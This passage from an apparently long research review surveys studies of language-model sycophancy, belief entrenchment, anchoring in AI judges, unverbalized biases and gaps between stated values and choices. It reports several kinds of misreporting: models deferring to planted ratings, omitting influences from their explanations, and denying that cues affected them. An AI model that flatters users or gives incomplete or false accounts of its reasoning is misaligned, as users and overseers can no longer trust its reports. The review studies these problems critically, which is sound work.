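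A model may also change its answer without being given an argument. In one experiment in *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), models rated moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then saw a planted rating that differed from theirs and was labeled as their own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. GPT-4o came to favor the planted rating over its original one in 91% of trials when the rating was labeled as its own, 44% when it was labeled as the user's and 17% when it was labeled as another AI's. Newer models were much less suggestible. GPT-5.4 adopted a rating labeled as its own in 12% of trials, only five percentage points more often than one labeled as another AI's.

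Training a model to defer less could make it more stubborn, even as its sycophancy score improves. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving further toward a user's belief than that belief justifies as evidence. It reports that reducing sycophancy, without deciding how much weight different information deserves, made models less responsive to their context in general.

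*BASIL* (2025) compares changes in a model's beliefs with those required by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. It finds sycophantic shifts across several models, but whether these shifts make the beliefs less rational depends on whether the model normally revises its beliefs too much or too little. If it revises them too little, pressure from the user could bring it closer to the right answer.

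### Drift toward the starting view

Bayes' rule also offers a test of open-mindedness that does not require anyone to know which arguments are good. Suppose a reasoner gives a claim $H$ a probability of $b$ and is about to see some evidence $e$. Before seeing it, the reasoner can list the possible results and the belief each would lead to. The average of those later beliefs, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each result is, must equal the present belief:

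$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H\mid e)=\sum_e P(H,e)=P(H)=b$$

Suppose a reasoner assigns a claim a probability of 0.8 and expects, with probability 0.8, to raise that to 0.95. The reasoner must expect to drop to 0.2 otherwise, because $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.2=0.8$. Mathematicians call a sequence of beliefs a martingale when the expected change is always zero, even if individual beliefs move a long way.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. They record a model's belief before and after a piece of reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

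$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b_{\text{prior}}+\varepsilon,\qquad \beta_1=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta b,\,b_{\text{prior}})}{\operatorname{Var}(b_{\text{prior}})}$$

If the expected change in belief is zero whatever the starting belief, the covariance between the two is zero, and so is the slope $\beta_1$. The estimated slope is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that higher starting beliefs go with larger rises or smaller falls. He et al. call this belief entrenchment, meaning that beliefs systematically tend to move further in the direction they already lean. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move away from the extremes.

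A small slope compounds over a chain of reasoning. If the slope is 0.10 per step and there is no drift at 0.5, each step multiplies a belief's distance from 0.5 by 1.10. A belief that starts at 0.8 then moves to 0.83, 0.86, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98, so a fairly confident model becomes almost certain in five steps. A belief that starts at 0.2 falls to about 0.02 over the same five steps. A sixth step would take the first belief past 1, so a straight line can only approximate what happens near the ends of the scale.

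He et al. tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events, judged opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept particular papers. They did each task with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically ("Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong"), and with an instruction to argue only for their existing belief, which gave 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction. When the models reasoned in a chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.037 for forecasting.

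The instructions made little difference except in forecasting. The overall average score was 0.075 with no instruction, 0.072 when the researchers told the models to think critically, and 0.082 when they told them to keep to their prior view. In forecasting, the chain-of-thought scores fell in the expected order, averaging about 0.02 when models were told to think critically, 0.03 with no instruction, and 0.06 when they were told to keep to their prior view.

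In paper review, all three negative scores come from models that had been told to stick to their existing belief, including −0.149 for DeepSeek V3. Yet a measure of entrenchment should go up under that one-sided instruction. The published averages also seem to ignore minus signs, since the 0.086 reported for paper review matches the individual scores only without them. With the signs restored, the chain-of-thought averages across all subjects are about 0.072 with no instruction, 0.067 with the critical instruction and 0.057 with the one-sided instruction. Either the one-sided instruction backfired in paper review, or the score did not capture its effect.

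The researchers also had two copies of a model debate each other. Of the 18 debate scores in forecasting, 12 were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Making a copy argue the other side therefore seems to remove much of the drift in forecasting, so the drift is not a fixed property of these models.

### What else could tilt the slope

A slope as small as 0.07 is sensitive to how researchers measure belief. Random error in the starting belief pushes the score down. When a rating is too high by chance, the measured starting belief goes up and the measured change goes down by the same amount, which looks like a retreat toward the middle. If errors at successive steps are unrelated and the ratings have reliability $\rho$, the result is

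$$\beta_{\text{observed}}=\rho\,\beta_{\text{true}}-(1-\rho)$$

If the true slope were 0.10 and the reliability 0.95, the observed slope would be 0.045. With this kind of noise, He and colleagues would have underestimated the drift.

Hedging has the opposite effect, because models often open cautiously and commit themselves later. Suppose a model's belief stays fixed, but its opening statement expresses only 90% of that belief's distance from 0.5 and the next step expresses all of it. The slope for that step is then about 0.11. Real underconfidence also produces a positive slope. The expected change is zero by the reasoner's own estimate of what it will find, but researchers average over real questions. That average matches the reasoner's expectation only if the starting beliefs are calibrated, so that claims rated 0.8 turn out true about 80% of the time. An underconfident forecaster who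 then reasons well will correctly move further from 0.5.

Some evidence counts against this kinder reading. In forecasting, He and colleagues found that set-ups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, even after controlling for the model, the instruction and the method of reasoning. If the models were correcting excessive caution, larger corrections should have improved the forecasts. But the analysis treats positive and negative scores alike, and the relationship did not appear in paper review.

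A more serious problem is that the ratings are GPT-4o's estimates as a reader, not those of the model that wrote the reasoning. The prompt asked GPT-4o, as an independent observer, to estimate the probability that the answer was correct after each step. A positive slope could therefore come partly from how GPT-4o is persuaded by what it reads. The first rating was meant to be its estimate before reading any of the reasoning, but it received all the steps at once. If the later steps shifted its early ratings even slightly toward the final one, the early ratings would already include part of the later change, and the slope would be positive even for an ideal reasoner.

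He et al. checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of other judges. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.78 with three other models, and 0.88 and 0.72 with two people who rated 20 and 18 problems, respectively. These correlations show good agreement about how strong a belief is, but they are weaker evidence of agreement about the small differences between one step and the next, which determine the score.

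The experiment also did not test openness to outside evidence, because the models received none while they reasoned. A model could become more confident while reasoning alone and still give way as soon as a user objected. The score does not seem to detect that kind of deference. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. He and colleagues tested that version before it was withdrawn, and it scored 0.070 on ChangeMyView, compared with 0.067 for the version available in May, though the prompts differed somewhat.

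All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published Martingale Scores for models released in 2026. DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, drifted significantly less than the others. Many current models are trained similarly, so they may drift less too.

The closest recent evidence comes from another experiment by Wang and Koch. For most models, they measured beliefs from the probabilities of the possible answers instead of relying on a judge. A model rated a moral dilemma, heard arguments from three copies of itself and rated the dilemma again. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max gained more confidence in their first answer when two copies opposed it and one supported it than when all three supported it. This resembles entrenchment. The size of the effect is uncertain because gains of up to 0.39 are hard to reconcile with starting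 probabilities that averaged at least 0.69 in every model. When all three copies disagreed, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max became less confident, as an open-minded reasoner might.

### Models told to be open-minded

*The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) compared how open-minded models reported being with how often they changed their minds. The researchers gave each model a "belief box", a few lines in the prompt listing a belief and its strength from 1 to 5, and assigned the model a level of open-mindedness on a similar scale. The model then answered a Big Five questionnaire, which scores open-mindedness from 0 to 100. Separately, it read an argument against its assigned belief about a case in professional ethics, and the researchers asked whether it had changed its mind.

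Both measures generally rose with the assigned level. As the level rose from 1 to 5, the questionnaire score of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rose from 2.7 to 56, and the model changed its mind more often. These results look better than those for the agreeable personas in the previous section, which barely affected sycophancy.

The behavioral measure was easier to satisfy here, though, because the model itself reported how strongly it still held the belief. The same prompt gave its assigned level of openness, so a model playing an open-minded character could give an answer that fit the role. He and colleagues had a different model read the reasoning, and found that telling models to think critically changed little.

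The match also fails when different models are compared. In another experiment, Bilgin and colleagues gave every model the highest level of openness and had it debate one or more opponents for four rounds.

| Model | Self-scored open-mindedness at the highest level | Changed its belief against one opponent | Changed its belief against four opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 71.3 | 15.2% | 8.3% |
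| Phi-4 | 56.0 | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.7 | 0% | 0.8% |

Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini rated themselves about equally open-minded, but in debates with a single opponent, one gave up its belief over a third of the time and the other never did. Llama 3.3 rated itself the most open-minded, but gave up its belief at a rate between those two.

GPT-4o-mini may have been right to keep its position, because the models began these debates with the position that had won when people argued the same cases, and their opponents defended the losing side. But GPT-4o-mini was also the least likely to change its position in the simpler test, where models started on the losing side in half of the trials, so good judgment probably does not fully explain its behavior.

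The questionnaire is a poor guide to whether a model will change its mind. In this version of the Big Five, open-mindedness means intellectual curiosity, imagination and an interest in art, and a person can have all of those and never concede a point. Bilgin and colleagues do not claim that the questionnaire measures open-mindedness in language models. They did not ask the models before a debate how likely they were to concede, a question that some of the self-prediction studies covered later do ask.

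## Experiments with anchors and details that should not matter

In studies of persuasion, nobody can say exactly how far a given argument should sway a model. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only a detail that gives no reason to decide differently, such as the number on a roulette wheel or a loan applicant's religion. They compare the model's decisions on the two versions of the case, then check whether its explanations mention the detail.

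Testing whether a detail affects a model's answers takes many runs, because a model can give different answers to identical text. If it approves one version of a loan application and rejects another with the detail changed, the cause may be the detail or chance. A consistent difference over hundreds of pairs is good evidence that the detail matters, provided nothing else changed with it. It is much weaker evidence about any single pair, so it is hard to tell whether the model explained a particular decision truthfully.

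### Measuring the pull of a number

The usual measure of anchoring is the anchoring index, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman. A researcher asks the same question after a low number and after a high one, then divides the difference in mean answers by the difference in anchors:

$$A=\frac{\bar y_{\text{high}}-\bar y_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}}-a_{\text{low}}}$$

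Suppose the anchors are 20 and 80, and the average answers are 40 and 55. The index is $(55-40)/(80-20)=0.25$, so the average answer rises by a quarter of a point for each point added to the anchor. An index of 0 means changing the anchor does not change the average answer, and an index of 1 means the average answer moves as far as the anchor does.

In the best-known human experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. As Kapetanovic and colleagues recount, the estimates were 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Dividing the 20-point difference between the estimates by the 55-point difference between the wheel numbers gives an anchoring index of 0.36.

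Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, put the same question to six small open models, along with new questions and new pairs of numbers in case the models' training data had covered the original. Most of the shifts were toward the higher anchor. Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer, by scoring the prompt with every combination of its four parts present or absent. That contribution did not always change in the same direction as the answers. The index therefore measures how far a model's answers shift, but gives little information about how the anchor causes the shift.

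### AI judges shown an earlier score

In the grading study from the first section, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4.1, mark 20 texts. Besides the summary described there, the texts included code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The pass mark was 4 out of 5. Each model marked every text with and without the note that gave a made-up earlier score and called the text a revision.

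| Judge | Change in average mark when it saw the note | 95% interval | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
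| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight gave lower marks by more than chance would explain, although the change was tiny for two of them. All the earlier scores were failing, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would have raised the marks.

Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the note nearly eliminated its response to the number itself, with the slope falling from 0.27 to −0.007, but did not reduce its overall drop on one summary. That drop was 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. The anchoring index alone would make the instruction appear fully effective, because the index compares one anchor with another and misses any effect that all anchors share. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason through each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63 points.

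GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to the text's earlier failure, regardless of the score. The researchers chose one piece of creative writing because it showed a strong effect. GPT-4.1 gave it an average mark of 5.00 without a note, 4.80 with a note that only labelled the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full note. For this piece, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the mark about as much as one of 3.9.

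The instruction helped more on the classification task mentioned earlier. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 219 messages that a company's compliance system had classified correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the instruction, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. On another 222 messages, which the system had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without the system's label and 11.3% with it. The instruction raised those figures to 29.7% and 22.5%, so GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer messages when it saw the wrong label.

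A warning can work better when it gives the judge a reason. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four judges whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges could see descriptions of both documents. In 24 cases, they also saw an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors from the descriptions alone, but only one when it also had the record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. When warned that the record was incomplete, all the judges except Gemma caught most of the errors that the record had caused them to miss, but false alarms also returned.

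The two warnings are not directly comparable. A record of replacements is real evidence, so a judge that relies on it is making a reasonable mistake. Shah and colleagues' warning also described a specific flaw in the record, and the judges had something better to use instead, whereas GPT-4.1 was only told to ignore what it had read.

### When anchors lose their pull

A model that is confident in its answer is harder to anchor, even if the answer is wrong. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) cites earlier work in which confidently wrong models could resist anchors, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. This may be why a quiz on well-known facts can make a model look immune to anchoring. Confidence does not obviously explain the grading results, in which marks fell by about 0.3 points for factual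 answers, creative writing and summaries but barely moved for code reviews.

Owusu and colleagues also looked for the effect inside four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, two from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. They gave each model 100 estimation questions with nine possible answers, after a sentence about a slot machine that showed a low or high number. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. They measured the competition between the correct answer and the anchor by the difference in their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

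$$m=\text{logit}(\text{correct answer})-\text{logit}(\text{anchor})$$

The anchor lowered $m$ in every model. To find out how, the researchers ranked the connections between the network's components by how much they seemed to contribute to this change. They then reran the control version, keeping only the top-ranked connections as they were and giving everything else its values from the run with the anchor. If $m$ stays close to its control value, the top-ranked connections account for most of the effect. In the Qwen model without instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests), 5% of the connections preserved 92% of the difference for low anchors.

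The important connections started mainly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models, and earlier in the Llama models. Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top-ranked connections, so a model doesn't seem to need separate mechanisms for being pulled up and down. Fine-tuning changed the connections more than the anchor's direction did. The top 5% from the instruction-tuned Qwen model preserved only 29% of the difference when the researchers tested them in the original model. A developer who removed anchoring by adjusting such connections would have to check again after further training. The experiment doesn't show whether any of these models could have reported the pull, because nobody asked them about the slot machine.

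Asking for several estimates might seem a simpler remedy. People often get closer to the truth when they estimate something twice and average the results. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for either one estimate or five with weights, and averaged the five. The anchors were the true answer multiplied and divided by 1.5, and the prompt said they came from a random-number generator. Because the answers ranged widely in size, Jhang computed the index from logarithms:

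$$A_{\log}=\frac{\ln \hat y_{\text{high}}-\ln \hat y_{\text{low}}}{\ln a_{\text{high}}-\ln a_{\text{low}}}$$

With Qwen3 8B, the average index fell from 0.946 to 0.338. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so typical answers given after the high anchor went from about 2.15 times those given after the low anchor to about 1.3 times. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the index rose from 0.039 to 0.197, and the gap between answers grew from about 3% to about 17%. Jhang presents these figures as descriptive, not as tests of a hypothesis.

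Averaging removes errors that differ between estimates, but not an error that all five share. Here the model wrote all five in one reply, with the anchor and any earlier estimates in context. That explains why the method can fail to help, but not why gpt-oss-120b got worse. Another of Jhang's experiments, on probability problems, suggests that the request itself can change the estimates. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points, while using those weights in the averaging changed it by about 0.05 points.

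### Influences that explanations leave out

Suppose an AI grader gives a lower mark because of an earlier score. When it explains the mark, it might deny that the score made a difference, leave the score out, or admit that the score lowered the mark. The denial would be false. Leaving the score out would make the explanation incomplete, but not false unless the grader also claimed to have listed everything that mattered. The admission would be accurate, although the score still should not have affected the mark.

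*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic search for unverbalized biases, which are factors that shift a model's decisions in a consistent direction but that the model rarely cites as reasons. A bias in this sense may or may not be unfair.

The search starts with a language model that reads 30 cases and proposes details that might matter. For each detail, it writes two versions of a case, one that plays the detail up and one that removes it or plays it down. Another model discards pairs in which something else changed too. The model under test then decides both versions, and the researchers count the pairs in which its decision flipped. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs in which only the first version succeeds and $n_-$ the number in which only the second does. With $N$ pairs in all, the size of the effect is

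$$\Delta=\frac{n_+-n_-}{N}$$

If the detail had no effect, flips would go either way equally often. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to be likely by chance. Finally, an AI reader reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs, and the search drops any detail that the model cited in more than 30% of them. A detail counts as cited even if the model dismisses it as "not a factor", but not if the model only repeats it from the application.

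Arcuschin and colleagues applied this search to seven models deciding on job interviews, loans and university places. Most of the effects they found were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Gender effects always favored women, and effects of race or ethnicity always favored minority applicants. The search also found preferences that earlier studies had not tested for by hand, such as one for formal writing in loan applications. To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to favor or disfavor certain details. The search found 85% of the preferences the model was told to hide and correctly set aside all of those it was told to state.

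The loan task varied one sentence about the applicant's religion across 2,500 applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it rejected one applicant, citing a worrying debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation would have seemed sensible on its own.

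That 12.4% is not as bad as it looks, because religion did not cause every flip. An effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs means that about 93 more flips favored the minority religion than went against it. The published $p$-value of about $9\times10^{-7}$ from McNemar's test implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favor and 130 against. Religion may have caused some of the 130, by counting against particular applicants, but others were probably chance. If all 130 were chance, and chance produced as many flips in the other direction, religion caused only about a quarter of all the flips. A model that cited religion exactly when it mattered would then still fall below the 30% limit. Claude Sonnet 4 cited it about half as often as that, so chance does not fully explain its low rate.

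Models do cite many of the factors that the search proposes. In the loan task, the search screened out 97% of the candidates for QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, because the model mentioned them. Arcuschin and colleagues write that such mentions account for 83% of the results without an unverbalized effect. Their printed tables show fewer, about 40 of 131, but the tables list only factors that at least one model left unmentioned. The screening is also generous to the models, because it removes a factor even when a model cites it in only 40% of the relevant cases.

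Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models. Its ordinary responses mentioned one race-related factor 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Its university admissions responses sometimes gave diversity as a reason to admit someone, but its loan responses described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect the decision, that statement is a false denial, but the search excludes it because it counts as a mention. The method therefore finds omissions but misses false denials, which contradict a model's behavior most directly.

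Sometimes a model omits something because of the format of its reply. The judges in Shah and colleagues' study made no comment on most of the errors they missed. When the researchers added an option for reporting that the record conflicted with the documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 14 of the 24 cases, but the other judges rarely or never did.

Researchers can also plant a reason in the model's own chain of thought, so they know exactly what the reason was. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the planted text told the model to leave an expected name, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some versions gave a mild reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had adopted Einstein's name. Others expressed hatred of humans, to test whether a model would hide a reason that made it look bad. Overall, the planted reasoning changed the models' answers, and the models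 did not say so.

### Denials and admissions

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether something had influenced them. In one task, five models chose which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones. The prompt contained no cue, a cue favoring one group, or the same cue favoring the other. A cue might be a user's preference, a survey result or an emotional appeal. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points, while repeating the question changed it by about 1 point.

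Some cues backfired. GPT-5.2 chose to save the young 57% of the time without a cue and about 70% of the time after the user said they preferred to save the old. In this task, 18% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both with reasoning switched off, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had affected their choice. The table covers only conditions in which the cue had a significant effect. The second task consists of questions about social stereotypes.

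| Model and task | Direction of the shift | Admitted an effect | Noticed the cue but denied an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, whom to save | Against the cue | 16.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2, stereotypes | Against the cue | 24.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2, whom to save | With the cue | 31.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2, stereotypes | With the cue | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, whom to save | Against the cue | 92.0% | 2.0% |
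| DeepSeek V3.2, whom to save | With the cue | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, stereotypes | With the cue | 50.1% | 47.0% |

The models almost always noticed the cue. They denied that it had any effect in 78% of trials where the shift went against it, the result Blandfort and colleagues emphasize. They admitted an effect in about 57% of trials where the shift followed the cue.

Many of the denials may be true. The researchers established each shift over a whole set of trials, and a cue that moves the overall rate by 15 points may leave most individual answers as they would have been anyway. If a cue changes at least a share $s$ of the answers, and the model denies its influence in a share $d$ of the trials, the share of false denials must be at least

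$$s+d-1$$

With $s=0.15$ and $d=0.78$ this is below zero, so the arithmetic does not prove that even one denial was false. For all of them to be true, the model would have to admit an effect in every trial where there was one, which is unlikely. But the 78% is not a rate of false statements. In one published example, GPT-5.2 said a remark favoring elderly people "didn't affect my choice" because the other option saved three people instead of two, and it might well have made that choice without the remark.

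The wording of the question may also have made denials more likely. A model that has just chosen the opposite of what a cue recommended can easily conclude that the cue had no effect, and an outsider reading the conversation would probably agree.

Larger effects would give a clearer test. In the stereotype task, DeepSeek V3.2 chose one group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding one sentence about what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would do changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named. If a model denied being influenced in 78% of trials under the larger of these effects, at least 26% of its statements would have to be false denials.

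The chains of thought give some reason for optimism. When a model with reasoning switched on saw a cue and chose to save a clearly smaller group, the main reason it gave usually referred to the cue. Across all the comparisons, models that said they would go along with a cue tended to shift more than those that said they rejected it, whose median shift was zero. But some models that never mentioned the cue shifted a great deal, so a reader could not assume that an unmentioned cue had no effect.

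If a model's explanation mentions a cue that influenced its decision, an operator can find and remove the cue, but it has still affected that decision. Training models to mention such influences, which a later section covers, could therefore make their explanations more accurate without making their decisions less dependent on the cues.

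## Stated principles compared with decisions in particular cases

The explanations in the previous section each concern one decision, whereas a principle also applies to new cases, so researchers can test it on them. They usually start by asking the model a general question, such as whether honesty matters more than sparing people's feelings. In separate conversations, they then give it cases in which the two values favor different options. For example, a friend asks for an opinion of a dull novel, and the model can be frank or kind. The researchers infer from many such choices which value the model puts first, then compare it with the stated priority to measure the stated–revealed gap.

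Inferring a model's principles from its decisions is the weakest step in the comparison. Someone has to decide which option counts as the honest one, and every case includes other details that could explain the model's choice, such as whether the book is already in print in a case about a novel.

### General questions and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions on subjects including moral dilemmas, risk, fairness and reciprocity. They put each question to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about ten wordings, then presented several cases that differed in one detail at a time. The models always had to choose between two options. The gap was the absolute difference between the share of wordings in which a model endorsed a principle and the share of cases in which its choices fit that principle. It averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for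 Gemini. For comparison, a model that endorsed a principle in 90% of wordings but followed it in 50% of cases would have a gap of 0.4.

Some of the average gap is noise, because the measure ignores the direction of each difference, so chance differences don't cancel out. If a model picked between the two options at random every time, and each share came from ten answers, the average gap would still be about 0.18.

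The researchers also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{KL}=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This measure averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign of a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But the formula uses only the same two shares. It gives 0.37 when the share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and about 1.2 when it falls from 0.99 to 0.59, although both are changes of 0.4. GPT-4.1's figure may be higher only because it answered the general questions more uniformly.

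Some of the cases do not contradict the principle they are meant to test. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a driverless car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation because a utilitarian, who wants the fewest deaths, would swerve both times. But GPT-4.1 had agreed only to sacrificing one person, and many people who accept that would hesitate to sacrifice two.

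The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 whether people generally put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when they choose a partner, and it said yes. It chose the more attractive woman with the lower income when playing a man called Peter, but the less attractive man with the higher income when playing a woman called Kate. Kate's choice does not contradict a claim about what people generally do. The difference between the two choices is more informative, because the researchers had changed only the names and genders. When they asked GPT-4.1 to justify Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and long-term stability and did not mention gender.

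Gu and colleagues left out a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, even when told to pick a side. They suspect that the model stayed neutral as a shallow strategy for avoiding criticism. The neutral answers could also be accurate if the model has no fixed priority, and a test that accepts only two answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

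### When "it depends" is an allowed answer

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the match between a model's stated values and its decisions depends on the answers it is allowed to give. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, and ranked the values by how often each one won. They then ranked the values again based on the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas that set the same values against each other. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between the values' positions in each ranking. In some set-ups, a model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

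| Neutral answers allowed when stating values | Neutral answers allowed in the dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | No | Usually higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

Llama's decisions in the dilemmas did not change between the 0.2 and 0.7 results. When it had to rank every pair of values, many of its answers were apparently close to arbitrary, and they hid a moderately good match on the pairs where it had a firm view. A gap found with forced choices on both sides, like the one Gu and colleagues report, is therefore weak evidence that a model abandons principles it holds, since it may never have held them.

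The 0.7 figure is limited because it covers only comparisons where the model gave a non-neutral answer. When models stated their values, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100%. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model answered neutrally on 90% of them, its ranking would be based on only 12 comparisons.

The bottom row of the table does not show a conflict between stated principles and choices, because Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from both rankings. If a model says "it depends" about privacy and truthfulness in general, and again when a dilemma sets them against each other, its two answers agree. The correlation leaves out both answers and is based only on the few remaining choices, which are weak evidence of the model's priorities.

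The middle row seems the fairest test for an AI agent. A model can reasonably decline to rank privacy and truthfulness in the abstract, but an agent that has found a colleague's private messages has to decide what to do, even if it decides to do nothing. In that set-up, more capable models also tended to match better, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between capability and match across 16 models. The other two set-ups showed no such trend.

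Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before it decided the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's decisions closer to its ranking, and it moved every Claude model's decisions further away. Later sections cover studies in which stated preferences did predict conduct, and others in which developers trained models on principles.

### Preferences that go in a circle

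Researchers can check whether a model's choices follow any ranking before checking whether they follow the one it states. Suppose a model chooses honesty over kindness in one case, kindness over loyalty in another, and loyalty over honesty in a third. Each choice might come with a sensible reason, but no ranking fits all three, because whichever value is ranked first, one of the choices puts another value above it. Preferences that never form such a circle are called transitive.

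Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether the moral judgments of five models were transitive: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The models read pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the morally worse one. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers used six sets of seven descriptions, from severe to mild, and presented the 21 pairs in each set in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They measured each choice by reading off the probability that the model would answer "1" or "2", rather than by repeating the question.

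In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking fit the choice that the model favored in every pair. Only eight sets fit a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and GPT-5.2 produced six of those. Wasson and colleagues emphasize how weak and unstable the rankings were. But 36 is far more than chance would produce. If a coin flip settled each of the 21 pairs, the probability of getting choices that fit a ranking would be

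$$\frac{7!}{2^{21}}=\frac{5040}{2{,}097{,}152}\approx 0.0024$$

or about one set in 400.

The researchers also allowed for a model that has several rankings and draws on a different one each time. Any ranking that places $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also places $x$ above $z$, so the probabilities in such a mixture must satisfy

$$P(x\succ z)\ \ge\ P(x\succ y)+P(y\succ z)-1$$

along with further conditions when there are seven options. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed this test. Most of the models' uncertainty therefore did not look like movement between several coherent moral outlooks.

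Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the circular preferences that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care moved from the worst of the seven to the second least bad. A model that chose whichever description came first could produce a consistent ranking if the researchers listed the principles in the same order throughout. Some of the 36 successes may therefore reflect the order of the descriptions instead of moral judgment.

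When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to share much the same ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the twelve individual sets. A small example shows how averaging can create an order that was never there:

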